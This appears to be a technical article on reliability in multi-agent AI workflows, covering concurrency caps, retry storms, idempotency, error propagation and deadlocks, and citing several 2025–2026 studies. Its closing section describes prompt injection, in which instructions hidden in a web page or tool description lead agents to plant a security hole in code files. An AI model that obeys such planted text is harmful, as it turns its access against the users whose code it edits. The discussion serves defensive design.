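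The disadvantage is that waiting tasks can block healthy ones. Google gives the example of a service with 1,000 threads, each of which handles one request at a time. The service receives 1,000 requests a second and normally finishes each in a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. Then 5 percent of requests start to hang until they reach a 100-second deadline. Those requests alone would need 5,000 threads. The service can now handle only about 20 percent of its traffic, and the other 80 percent of requests fail.

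The same thing could happen to the 200 files. If ten of them make their agents hang, those agents will eventually hold ten of the 16 slots and leave six for everything else. A time limit on each attempt would free the slots sooner. Google also suggests limiting any one client to a quarter of the threads. An orchestrator could similarly limit tasks waiting for the same broken tool to four of its 16 slots.

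Keeping the slot therefore works better when most tasks are failing for the same reason, while releasing it works better when a few tasks fail for unrelated reasons. An orchestrator that can't distinguish these cases could release slots by default and use a circuit breaker to stop admitting tasks when failures become common.

### Retry storms

A retry storm is an overload that persists because clients resend failed requests faster than the system recovers. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small one. The server handles an average of 10 requests a second, and clients send 9.5. A client that receives no answer within nine seconds sends the request again, up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5. The server's queue is still full ten minutes later.

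The overload sustains itself as follows:

1. The surge leaves about 100 requests in the queue, so a new request waits about ten seconds.
2. After nine seconds, the client gives up and sends a copy. The original stays in the queue.
3. The server spends its time on requests that clients have already abandoned, while the copies keep the queue long.
4. The next requests also wait too long, and their clients send copies as well.

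Researchers call this a metastable failure. The system can settle into either a healthy state or an overloaded one, and tends to stay there. In the simulation, the queue emptied quickly when the researchers reduced new requests to 8 a second.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace the cause to how the server and client interact. The server works through its queue and the client resends unanswered requests. Each behavior is reasonable alone, but together they prevent recovery. In their model, the server can handle 35 requests per step and receives only 30 new ones, but after a long enough surge it still falls behind because it keeps processing copies of requests it has already answered. They note that limiting the number of retries doesn't remove the problem, which fits the earlier simulation, where clients stopped after three.

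Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025), in *RetryGuard*, measured a retry storm on real cloud services. They sharply increased traffic to an AWS program that writes to a database. The program scaled up almost at once, but the database took nearly 20 minutes to catch up. Meanwhile, retries raised the program's average response time by up to 2,000 percent, and the database ended up with about 20 percent more capacity than it needed. When they repeated the test without retries, the extra delay disappeared.

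Their model also shows why p in the retry formula isn't a fixed number. When demand exceeds capacity, the chance that an attempt fails is:

p = (1 − capacity/demand)^(1/r)

Suppose demand is 1.5 times capacity. Without retries, a third of requests fail. With up to three attempts per request, the probability p that an attempt fails rises to about 0.69, and load grows to about 3.3 times capacity. A third of requests still fail, because the service can't complete any more work than before.

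### When a cap breaks the loop

A cap can prevent this kind of storm if it keeps the wait at the service shorter than the time limit after which clients resend. By Little's law, the wait is roughly the number of requests at the service divided by the number it handles per second. This gives a rule of thumb:

requests at the service < requests handled per second × time limit in seconds

The simulated server's threshold is 90 requests (10 × 9). That agrees with the simulation study, in which the server remained prone to the storm at queue lengths above 90, although another part of the analysis puts the tipping point nearer 65. With only 16 agents as clients, each sending one request at a time, the longest wait would be about 1.6 seconds, so the loop couldn't start.

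A cap that is too high doesn't help. Alvaro and colleagues also modeled a front server that passes requests to a second server and waits for the answers. The front server's 32 threads act as a concurrency limit, but the second server handles only 2.8 requests a second. It needs more than 11 seconds to clear 32 requests, and the time limit is five seconds. By the rule of thumb, the cap would have to be below 14. In their model, this system could take about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle into its normal behavior.

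The rule applies to the number of requests at the service, which a cap on agents may not limit. If an agent abandons a slow request and sends another, the service may be working on both. Several workflows may also share one service, and ten workflows capped at 16 agents each can send it 160 requests at once.

Queued tasks can also sustain an overload. With 16 slots and ten-minute tasks, the orchestrator normally starts fewer than two agents a minute. If overload makes each agent fail after ten seconds, the orchestrator starts 96 a minute to refill the slots. No more than 16 agents ever run at once, but the service has to handle about 60 times as many new ones, each of which begins by sending its full instructions. This continues until the queue is empty or the orchestrator pauses new starts.

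### Delays and retry budgets

Exponential backoff is the usual way to give a service time to recover. The wait doubles after each failure, for example from one second to two and then four. Doubling isn't enough when many agents fail together, because they all wait the same time and retry at once. Programmers therefore add a random delay, called jitter. Google recommends spreading retries randomly over the waiting period, because otherwise even a brief network fault can produce waves of retries that reinforce themselves.

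Researchers disagree about how much backoff helps. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that it eliminates the failure in their model, while Tavori and colleagues found in simulations that many useless retries and long delays remained even with backoff and jitter. The results probably differ because the two groups studied different kinds of overload. In Farahbakhsh's model, demand falls below capacity after the surge, so a pause gives the server enough time to catch up. In Tavori's simulations, demand stays above capacity for minutes, so waiting only delays the failures.

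RetryGuard, the second group's tool, is meant for the longer kind. It measures the share of requests that a service rejects. If that share stays above a threshold for a set time, such as 20 percent for 30 seconds, RetryGuard switches off retries but lets first attempts through. It restores retries gradually once rejections fall.

In the AWS tests, each run three times, RetryGuard reduced retries per request from 2.09 under an AWS default policy to 0.05. The share of requests that failed hardly changed, at 18.8 percent compared with 19.8 percent. In a second test, on an application made of several connected services, the peak number of running copies fell from 616 to 209 and the average response time fell from 5.17 to 4.02 seconds. But RetryGuard needs careful settings, because making it react after shorter periods raised the rejection rate under normal load from 1.0 to 5.3 percent.

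Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest a similar priority, in which the server handles first attempts before retries. This makes sense for overloaded services but can backfire when agents have a bad instruction or an expired credential, because each first attempt spreads the fault to a new task, while a retry only repeats it on a task already affected.

A retry budget limits retries across the whole system. Google allows at most three attempts per request and also limits retries to 10 percent of each client's requests. When a service is rejecting most of its traffic, three attempts per request nearly triple the load, but the 10 percent limit keeps it to about 1.1 times the original. A simpler version, also from Google, allows each process 60 retries a minute and doesn't retry failures beyond that.

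For the 200 files, a 10 percent budget would allow about 20 retries. If every attempt fails, the run makes about 220 attempts instead of 600. But the same budget is too small for a run where 30 percent of attempts fail for ordinary reasons. About 60 files would fail the first time, and the 20 retries would complete about 14 of them, leaving 46 unfinished. Google's figure suits services that rarely fail. A team should measure how often its agents fail in a normal run before it sets the budget.

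### The HiveMind experiments

*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing caps and retries for agents. HiveMind is a program that sits between agents and a model provider and controls the requests between them. It caps simultaneous requests, by default at five for Anthropic's models and ten for OpenAI's. It also tracks rate limits, adjusts the cap when the provider slows down, sets token budgets, and retries failed requests without notifying the agent.

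The researchers built it after an incident on April 15, 2026. They had started 11 Claude Code agents at once to write scripts demonstrating security flaws, all sharing one account key and one network connection point. Three agents failed, two from dropped connections and one from a server error. Each had used about 45,000 tokens, so the failures wasted about 135,000 tokens and 15 minutes of work. The researchers say all 11 would have succeeded if started five seconds apart. That is plausible, but they don't report repeating the run to confirm it.

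The main tests ran simulated agents against a mock server that imitates a model provider. Each agent sent a series of requests and stopped at the first error it couldn't recover from. The tests covered seven scenarios, each with and without HiveMind.

| Scenario | Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
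| micro-5 | 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
| micro-10 | 10 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| micro-20 | 20 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| micro-50 | 50 | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |
| replay-11 (based on the incident) | 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| stress | 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| latspike (sudden delays) | 10 | 60 | none | 100% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the samples are small. In micro-10, one agent accounts for 10 percent. The unprotected agents also did much worse in the imitation of the incident, where eight of 11 died, than agents did in the incident itself, where three died. Runs with HiveMind generally took longer, because it made requests wait for the rate limit while the unprotected agents failed quickly.

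The researchers then repeated the replay-11 scenario with parts of HiveMind switched off:

| Version | Agents that died, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0 |
| Without the cap on requests | 0 |
| Without rate-limit tracking | 0 |
| Without automatic adjustment of the cap | 1 |
| Without retries | 7 |
| Only the cap on requests | 9 |

The workflow with only a cap did no better than the one with no protection, which had lost eight agents in the earlier comparison. Agyemang and colleagues had expected the cap to be enough, but concluded that coordinated retries matter more.

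That conclusion fits the scenario tested, but it may not apply to others. In replay-11, 13 percent of requests fail at random, however few agents are running. An agent that makes ten requests without retries has about a 75 percent chance of hitting at least one of these errors, which a cap can't prevent. The micro scenarios, where crowding is the only cause of failure, would have been a fairer test of the cap. The version without a cap also kept HiveMind's other controls, some of which hold back requests too.

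The full system lost two of its 11 agents (18 percent) in the first comparison and none in the second, although both used the same scenario. The researchers don't explain the difference, which could be chance. If each agent had an 18 percent risk of dying, all 11 would survive in about one run in nine.

The researchers tested HiveMind on two real model servers, both running on a local machine. All ten agents survived with and without HiveMind because the servers queued excess requests instead of rejecting them. The tests therefore don't show whether HiveMind helps agents survive when a real server rejects requests. They do show that it adds less than three milliseconds per request. The researchers list trials with commercial providers as future work.

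The design does address a real weakness of separate retries. If ten agents hit a rate limit together and each retries on its own, they may all return at once and hit it again. HiveMind sends every retry back through the same cap, so they can't all go out together. The formula for its waits is:

wait = base × 2^k + a random amount between 0 and base, up to a maximum

Here k is the attempt number. The random part doesn't grow with the rest of the wait. With a base of one second, agents that failed together would all retry within a second of each other, even after waiting half a minute. HiveMind's cap would handle that burst, but agents using this formula without the cap could collide again.

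### Restarting an agent

Repeating a model request uses extra tokens and time but usually changes nothing else, because the agent hasn't yet acted on an answer. A restarted agent may have edited files, sent messages or changed a database before the restart. It may also do the work differently the second time, since a language model can respond differently to the same instruction.

In Claude Code, an agent that produces no output for too long starts over from the same prompt. Anthropic says the new attempt doesn't receive the record of the old one, but files that the old attempt changed stay changed. An agent can restart up to five times, including restarts the user requests. If the sixth attempt also stalls, the agent fails.

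Suppose the old function in the 200 files takes its time limit in seconds and the new one takes milliseconds, so the instruction says to multiply each limit by 1,000. An agent changes three of the five calls in a file from 30 to 30,000 and then stalls. Its replacement gets the file with no explanation of what has changed. If it multiplies all five limits, three of them become 30,000,000 milliseconds, or more than eight hours. A script can prevent this by restoring the original file before each attempt.

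When a whole workflow is relaunched, Claude Code goes through the agents in the order they started and reuses their saved results up to the first failure. The failed agent and every agent after it run again, even those that had finished. If agents A, B, C and D start in that order and only B fails, a relaunch reuses A's result and reruns B, C and D.

Relaunching a large fan-out from the first failed agent can repeat most of the job. If five of 200 agents fail at random positions, the first failure comes on average at about the 34th agent, so a relaunch reruns around 167 agents to repair five files. Many of those agents will work on files that already contain finished edits.

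How much work a relaunch repeats also depends on how the user stopped the run. Stopping a single agent counts as a failure, so a later relaunch repeats everything after it. If the user stops the whole workflow, no agent counts as failed, so finished agents keep their results and only those that were still running start over. Claude Code relaunches a stopped workflow only after its old agents have exited, which prevents two copies of an agent from working at once.

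If correcting a bad instruction changes the prompt for every file, the first agent's prompt no longer matches the saved run, and all 200 agents run again. A full rerun is the right outcome for a common-cause fault, but the agents will start from the wrong edits unless someone undoes them first.

### Making actions safe to repeat

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the time limit to 30,000" is idempotent, but "multiply the time limit by 1,000" isn't. Where possible, instructions for agents should describe the desired result instead of a change to the current state.

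Some actions, such as sending an email or charging a card, can't work that way. The online course *System Design Fundamentals* (leanstudy.pages.dev) describes a payment that goes through, but the confirmation gets lost. The program tries again, and the customer pays twice. The standard protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the program sends with the request. If the payment service receives the same label again, it returns the earlier result instead of charging the card again.

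With agents, the orchestrator should create the key, because a restarted agent would probably generate a new one. The orchestrator should build the key from values that stay the same across attempts, such as the name of the run, the file and the step. A timestamp or random number would change with each attempt. Claude Code blocks both in workflow scripts so that a relaunched script makes the same calls as before.

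Without a key, retries can create many duplicates. If each agent opens a code review request before it fails, the 278 attempts in the first example would produce 278 requests for 200 files. A lower concurrency limit would spread these requests over more time but wouldn't reduce their number. DZone, a site for software developers, advises against retrying some operations, such as submitting a job to a queue that already stores jobs reliably, because a second submission only creates a duplicate.

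### Setting aside tasks that keep failing

Some tasks will never succeed, however often they run. For example, a file may be too long for the model, or it may be in a folder the agent isn't allowed to change. If the orchestrator retries such tasks without limit, each one can hold a slot indefinitely, and 16 of them would stop a 16-slot workflow.

The usual solution is to move a task to a separate list, often called a dead-letter queue, after a set number of failures. With a limit of three attempts, ten files that always fail use 30 attempts, which adds about 19 minutes to a 16-slot run. The orchestrator can save that time too if it recognizes permanent errors. Google advises against retrying malformed requests or other permanent errors, since they will never succeed.

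The list should record the error from each attempt and any changes the agent made before it failed. The record of changes helps with the half-edited files, and the errors can reveal a common cause. If three of the first ten tasks end up on the list with the same permission error, the problem is probably the credential, and the orchestrator should stop admitting new tasks.

Once someone has fixed the problem, it is usually better to start a new workflow with only the files on the list. In Claude Code, a saved workflow can take a list of files as input, so a team could process the five failed files again without rerunning the 167 agents that a relaunch might involve.

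## What happens when tasks depend on one another?

The 200 file edits in the earlier examples were independent, so a mistake in one file stayed there. In many workflows, though, some agents build on others' output, so one agent's mistake can spread into the work that depends on it.

Suppose a company wants a report on 20 supplier contracts. Twenty agents each read one contract and extract its price, renewal date and notice period. Four more agents each merge five extractions into a regional summary, and a final agent writes the report from the four summaries. Programmers draw such a workflow as a dependency graph, a diagram of which tasks need other tasks' outputs. This graph has 25 tasks in three stages.

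If the agent that reads contract 3 gives the renewal year as 2027 instead of 2026, the first regional summary will probably repeat the mistake, and so will the report. The company may then miss its chance to cancel. The error can affect all three tasks whether the cap is 1 or 20, because the cap limits how many tasks run at once but doesn't change which tasks depend on one another.

### How small error rates add up

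If each extraction has a 2 percent chance of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance that all inputs are correct is:

- for one merge, 0.98^5 ≈ 0.90
- for the report, 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

About a third of reports would therefore rest on at least one wrong extraction, even though each agent is right 98 percent of the time. For 95 percent of reports to rest on no wrong extractions, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.26 percent, or one contract in 390. Neither result depends on the concurrency cap.

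*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) does the same kind of multiplication for five linked tax decisions, but cautions that errors in agent workflows are rarely independent. For example, a wrong product classification can lead to the wrong tax rate. In the contract workflow, agents that run on the same model may all misread the same unusual clause. If errors always occurred together, 98 percent of reports would have no wrong inputs, but the other 2 percent would have 20.

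A check between stages lowers the risk. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit on how often work fails when n agents do parts of it separately and a final step combines their results. If errors are independent and any surviving error spoils the result, the combined result fails at most n times as often as a single agent. In the example with 20 agents, it fails 33 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a single agent. That is about 17 times as often, within the limit of 20.

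A checker that catches three-quarters of the errors before the merges would cut the error rate per extraction to 0.5 percent. Only about 10 percent of reports would then have a wrong input. This assumes the checker is equally likely to catch every error, but a wrong year in the right format is probably harder to spot than a missing price.

### Do later agents repeat errors or correct them?

These calculations assume that a merge always passes an error on. Several studies have tested whether agents pass errors on, but none seems to vary the cap while keeping the rest of the workflow fixed, so they are better evidence of how errors spread than of how much a cap helps.

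*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that later agents in a chain can reduce errors. The researchers ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields, and each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed or weakened some true claims along with the false ones.

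In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim among agents that repeatedly reused each other's messages. Between 82 and 100 percent of the agents eventually adopted it, depending on how the team was connected. The researchers also built an add-on that traces where claims came from and intervenes in messages. They report that it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs.

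The difference may come from what the later agents could check. Jamshidi's agents had the original question and could draw on their general knowledge. A merge agent that receives only "renewal: 2027" can't tell that the contract says 2026. Giving it the contracts would let it check, but reading all five would repeat much of the first stage's work.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of contagion. In each round, an agent that has adopted the error passes it to each reader with probability β, and an agent that has adopted it drops it with probability δ. If s is the probability that an agent currently holds the error, then:

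next s = (1 − δ)s + (1 − s) × (probability that at least one source passes it on)

A small error tends to grow when βρ > δ. The spectral radius of the graph, ρ, measures how strongly its connections feed back on themselves. For five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4. The researchers fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for this kind of team, so βρ is about 1.5, far above δ.

In the contract workflow, information flows only one way, so ρ is zero and the error can't grow through feedback, but it can still reach the report. If each reader adopts it with probability 0.92, the fitted value for layered teams, the report will contain it about 85 percent of the time (0.92²). The growth condition is therefore a poor safety test for one-way workflows. The model counts time in rounds and has no term for the number of agents running at once. A lower concurrency cap would make each round take longer but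 wouldn't change what happens in it.

Whether other agents can outvote a mistaken one also matters. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three language models in six kinds of multi-agent workflow, on questions that required facts from several documents. Putting an error into one agent's input lowered average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while putting it into the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points.

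The small drop for a single error is less reassuring for the contract workflow, where only one agent reads each contract. In setups such as voting and debate, several agents work on the same question, so the others can correct one bad input. A second reader for every contract would add 20 tasks, but the merge could then compare the two answers.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared team structures across 260 combinations of models, tasks and teams. They report an "error amplification" factor for each:

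| Team structure | Error amplification factor |
|---|---|
| Agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 17.2 |
| Agents discuss their answers with each other | 7.8 |
| An orchestrator directs agents that can also talk to each other | 5.1 |
| An orchestrator directs the agents and checks their work | 4.4 |

The factor of 17.2 estimates, from the text the agents generated, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. The multi-agent teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The amplification factor also didn't predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the figures 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its theorem, but they measure something different from what the theorem limits. These teams had at most four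 agents, so the theorem's limit would be 4, below both figures.

A workflow can also break a rule without any agent making an obvious mistake. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated workplaces to study such failures. In one, five service agents deal with the same customer. Each can grant credit up to its own limit, but together they can exceed the company's limit for that customer. A concurrency limit of one wouldn't prevent this, because the agents already act one after another.

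Parallel work would add another way to exceed the spending limit. If the company allows $100 and has already paid $60, two agents could check the balance at the same moment and each pay another $30, bringing the total to $120. Running only one agent at a time would prevent this clash, but so would a payment system that checks the balance and pays in a single step.

Ma and colleagues separately record whether a failure occurred, whether a later step caught it, and whether it reached the final decision. They also record whether the agents completed the original task, because a customer can get a satisfactory answer even when the company has overpaid. They report recurring failures across the risks they tested.

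### Barriers and pipelines

The cap matters when somebody might catch the error before another agent reads it. The time they have to do so depends on the order in which the orchestrator starts tasks.

A barrier makes the workflow wait until every task in a stage has finished, so no merge starts until all 20 extractions are done. A pipeline starts each merge as soon as its own five extractions are ready. In the table, every task takes ten minutes, and a ready merge in the pipeline takes the next free slot. The extraction for contract 3 finishes at minute 10, but its output is wrong. Somebody notices the error at minute 25, and the orchestrator then holds back any task that would use that output.

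| Cap | Order | First merge starts | Report starts | Run would end | Tasks affected by minute 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | barrier | minute 40 | minute 50 | minute 60 | 1 |
| 5 | pipeline | minute 10 | minute 60 | minute 70 | 2 |
| 16 | barrier | minute 20 | minute 30 | minute 40 | 2 |
| 16 | pipeline | minute 10 | minute 30 | minute 40 | 2 |
| 20 | either | minute 10 | minute 20 | minute 30 | 3 |

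With a barrier, a lower cap leaves more time to catch the mistake before the first merge. That time is 30 minutes at a cap of 5, 10 minutes at a cap of 16 and zero at a cap of 20. In the pipeline, the first merge starts at minute 10 whatever the cap. If nobody notices the mistake, it can reach three tasks in every row.

With a cap of 5, the pipeline also takes ten minutes longer, because the early merges take slots from the remaining extractions. Pipelines save time when slow tasks in different branches can overlap. Suppose there are 20 slots, contract 20 takes an hour to read, and the first region's merge also takes an hour. A barrier delays that merge until contract 20 has been read, so the whole run takes 130 minutes. With a pipeline, the merge overlaps with the reading, and the run takes 80 minutes.

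A barrier is a convenient place for a check, though it doesn't check anything itself. A reviewer who sees all 20 extractions together might notice that one contract renews a year later than similar ones. In a pipeline, each extraction could have its own reviewer before the merge, but this would require up to 20 more tasks.

Claude Code supports both approaches. A script can put all 20 extractions in one parallel set and wait for them all to finish, which creates a barrier. It can also run the four regions in parallel, each with its own set of five extractions followed by a merge, so that each merge waits only for its own region's contracts.

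*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an error may contaminate everything after it in a pipeline, but may stay local if an orchestrator compares the agents' results with independent evidence. An orchestrator can also spread an error by sending one false premise to every agent. The work recommends testing a workflow with deliberate faults instead of judging it from a diagram. For example, a team could put a wrong date into one extraction and check whether the error reaches the report.

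### When other tasks have already read the error

Stopping the agent that made a mistake may be too late by the time somebody raises an alert. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested this on a smart-home service. A planning agent wrote a schedule with one wrong entry. An assistant read the schedule, answered questions, sometimes switched a lamp, and kept the conversation in a shared memory. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule.

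In the late-alert test, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. In a typical run without any intervention, 15 of the 81 tasks had already used the bad schedule by then, and the assistant had sent seven wrong lamp commands. Another 13 were still preventable. The researchers compared several responses, with five runs for each:

| Response to the late alert | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Answers based on the bad schedule | Automation commands that still ran, out of 10 |
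|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the bad schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future messages | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Trace who read the schedule and pause them | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Trace who read it and withdraw only lamp access | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule had no effect because the assistant already had it in memory. When the alert came before the assistant first read the schedule, blocking it prevented every wrong lamp command and kept all 45 answers correct. A fast alert therefore matters more for simple responses like blocking than for responses that trace the error.

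Airlock, the researchers' system, provides the two tracing responses. It records which agent has read which output and, after an alert, follows those records forward from the bad output to restrict the agents that used it. In the smart-home test, pausing those agents worked no better than stopping the planner's team, because the automation agent belonged to neither group. Withdrawing only lamp access kept the assistant running, but nearly all its answers relied on the wrong schedule.

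Tracing had a clearer advantage in workflows where the error crossed between teams. The researchers tested each response 54 times on workflows with seven agents and several dependency graphs. Stopping the source's team prevented all further harmful actions in only 15 tests. Stopping every task that could depend on the source prevented them in all 54, but in a typical test 38 percent of the healthy work at risk survived. Airlock also prevented them in all 54, and it preserved 83 percent of that work when it paused affected agents and 100 percent when it chose narrower restrictions.

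The lower figure for stopping every possible dependent shows why the map of planned connections isn't enough to decide which tasks to stop. An agent may have permission to read an output but never read it, or may have read it before the error appeared. If contract 3 is wrong, the first merge and the report are at risk, but the other three merges can continue.

Other responses also have drawbacks. With LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, the researchers returned to a saved state from before the fault and reran everything from there. This prevented further harm in all 18 tests, but preserved only 16 percent of the healthy work without redoing it. It also repeated 25 external actions, which would be a problem for agents that send emails or make payments.

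The controlled tests used scripted workers instead of language models, but the researchers also ran Airlock with real models in a smart home. They corrupted a calendar entry that agents used to prepare meeting rooms, and the model that read the entry accepted it in every run. Airlock stopped all wrong device commands and announcements after the alert. When the fault was in the main planner's copy, the assistant still answered five of six questions correctly after losing access to those actions, whereas pausing the affected agents left all six unanswered.

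Airlock also has limits. Its main tests supplied an alert that pointed to the right source, and finding that source is often the difficult part. In a larger test with 63 simulated sites, its records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harm.

Finding the source of an error can be hard because every agent that receives the error may look faulty. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time and tried to identify it from changes in the team's outputs. They found the right agent 43 percent of the time when they looked only at each agent's own decline, and 77 percent of the time when they subtracted the decline explained by earlier agents.

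A lower cap could help after an alert by leaving more tasks in the queue. In Zhan's workflows, the agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when a late alert arrived. The other 75 would have come from work that had not yet run. The researchers didn't vary a cap, though, so their tests don't show how much difference one would make.

Repair can also repeat work that the error didn't affect. After someone corrects the instruction for contract 3, only its extraction, the first merge and the report need to run again. But a relaunch in Claude Code also repeats every agent that starts after the corrected one. If the extractions start in order and the merges wait for all of them, the relaunch runs 23 of the 25 agents again.

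### Missing results

A failed extraction can do as much harm as a wrong one if the merge runs without any indication that a result is missing. If a contract script drops empty results, as Claude Code's example script does, the first merge may receive four extractions instead of five and produce a summary that looks complete.

This could happen often in a large workflow. If each extraction has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently, about 64 percent of reports covering 20 contracts will leave out at least one (1 − 0.95^20).

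Removing the gap can also move other results into the wrong place. Suppose a script removes empty results and then divides the list into groups of five. If contract 3 is missing, every later contract moves up one position. Contracts 6, 11 and 16 end up in the wrong regions, so one failed extraction damages all four summaries and the report. A smaller cap doesn't help, because the damage comes from how the script handles the list.

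How the script calls an agent can affect whether anyone notices a failure. According to Anthropic, an agent that stalls on every attempt ends the run with an error if the script calls it directly, but only leaves a gap in the results if it runs in a parallel group. A script could therefore stop when the final report agent stalls but continue when an extraction agent does, even though both failures leave the company without a complete report.

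Scripts can also require an agent's answer to follow a fixed format. By default, Claude Code allows five attempts to produce a valid answer before the call fails. This can catch an extraction with no renewal date, but not one with the wrong year, such as 2027 instead of 2026.

It is safer to label each result with its contract and compare the labels with the original list before merging. If a contract has no result, the script can retry it, stop, or tell the merge agent to list that contract as missing. The label has to stay attached to the summary, or the report agent may drop the warning. Claude Code's built-in research workflow handles a similar problem by listing claims as unverified when its checking agents couldn't examine them.

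### Dependencies missing from the plan

An orchestrator can only wait for dependencies that are specified in its plan. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a plan that omits the dependency between reading a program's login code and analyzing it. The analysis may then start before the reading has finished. The software that runs the plan doesn't detect the omission, because the plan is still a valid graph.

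A plan can also have the right connections but the wrong rule for combining them. A merge that should wait for all five extractions might start when any one of them finishes. It would then miss up to four contracts even though no agent failed.

A low concurrency cap can hide a missing dependency. If the plan doesn't specify that the fourth merge needs contract 20, a cap of one will still give the right result as long as contract 20 comes before the merge in the queue. With a higher cap, the merge may start while another agent is still reading the contract. A workflow that passes its tests at a cap of one can therefore fail when somebody raises the cap, even though the instructions haven't changed.

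Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, come closest to testing this. They gave teams of agents four coding tasks and compared four ways of running them: one at a time, in parallel with few ordering rules, in parallel following the plan's task order, and in parallel with extra rules to prevent conflicts over files and data. They averaged each result over five runs. As parallelism increased, agents more often read unfinished work or relied on information that another agent had changed.

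The results depended on the task. The instructions for the easiest task already included the important dependencies. In that task, later agents repaired earlier faults, and the least coordinated version was up to 2.4 times faster and about 26 percent cheaper. Two other tasks had vaguer descriptions, and their plans were defective no matter how the agents ran them.

The last task was to remove an outdated argument from Django, a widely used web framework. Agents working one at a time completed it without errors. When they worked in parallel, following the task order, they took about 40 percent less time but produced broken code. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning agent to find the missing dependencies. The repaired plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as working one at a time.

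Their account of the Django task shows why waiting isn't always enough. One agent deletes a stored value that the planner doesn't expect to be needed. Another agent starts after the deletion but writes code that still uses the value. The fault occurs even though the two agents run in the correct order and never overlap. This second agent also edits the same test file as a third agent, and one of them silently overwrites the other's work. Running those two one at a time would prevent simultaneous edits, but the later agent would also have to read the current version of the file.

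Working one at a time is effectively a cap of one, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the cap. The other versions changed both the ordering rules and the amount of parallel work, and the study didn't compare caps such as 5 and 16 under the same rules.

### Parents that block their children

A cap can also stop a workflow completely when agents start other agents. Suppose the contract workflow has six slots, and the first six agents each find a long appendix. Each starts a child agent to read it and waits for the answer. The six parents hold all six slots, so the children must queue until a parent finishes, but no parent can finish until its child does.

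Programmers call this a deadlock. No one seems to have published a test of it in agent workflows, but it follows from the slot rules when parents keep their slots and children count toward the same cap.

With one more slot, the children could run one at a time, and six ten-minute children would take an hour. But if the first child waits for a helper of its own, the helper can't start because all seven slots are full, and the workflow stops again. At least one slot must always be available to an agent that can finish without waiting for a new agent.

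The problem may appear only on some machines. Six parents and six children fit into 16 slots, but the same workflow blocks on a machine with a cap of six. Lowering the cap to contain faults can therefore cause a workflow to block. A rule that counts failures won't detect this, because every agent is waiting and none has failed.

Parents could release their slots while they wait. The six children would then start at once, and the parents would return to the queue when the answers arrived. But the cap would no longer limit the number of open agents. Twenty parents could be waiting with half-finished work while six other agents run. Returning parents also need priority, or they may wait behind new tasks that open more work.

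Separate pools avoid this by reserving slots for each level. With four slots for parents and two for children, a child can always start eventually, as long as children don't start agents of their own. But reserved slots may sit idle. If no contract needs a helper, the 20 extractions take 50 minutes with four slots instead of 40 with six. Each additional level of nesting needs another pool, which leaves fewer slots per pool.

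A depth limit removes the problem by preventing agents from starting children. Each contract then has to be small enough for one agent, or the orchestrator has to split it in advance. If an agent discovers the long appendix only after it starts, it could return a request for help and stop. The orchestrator would run the helper and then start a new agent to complete the extraction. The new agent would need a record of what the first one had learned, and reading it would take extra time and tokens.

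Time limits are a useful backup. The software beneath Airlock gives tasks deadlines and ends those that exceed them, which would eventually free the slots. But ending the parents would also discard their unfinished work, and if the orchestrator restarted all six, they could block one another again.

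## Does a limit still hold when an agent is compromised?

Unlike an agent that simply overruns its time limit, an attacker may be trying to get around it. Anyone who controls a web page, file or message that an agent reads can hide an instruction in it, which is known as prompt injection. An agent that follows the instruction is compromised. It keeps its slot, tools and credentials, but now acts for the attacker.

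*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks and traces many of them to one weakness: the system doesn't separate text that an agent should only read from instructions that it should follow. This text can come from a web page, but even a tool's description can steer an agent before the agent uses the tool.

Suppose the 200 agents that replace the outdated function all read the same web page about it. An attacker has hidden an instruction on the page for agents to add a security hole to their files, and 5 percent of agents obey. If the agents pass nothing to each other, this is a common-cause fault, and the earlier estimate applies. At a cap of 16 with a fifteen-minute delay, about 40 agents are exposed and two of them obey.

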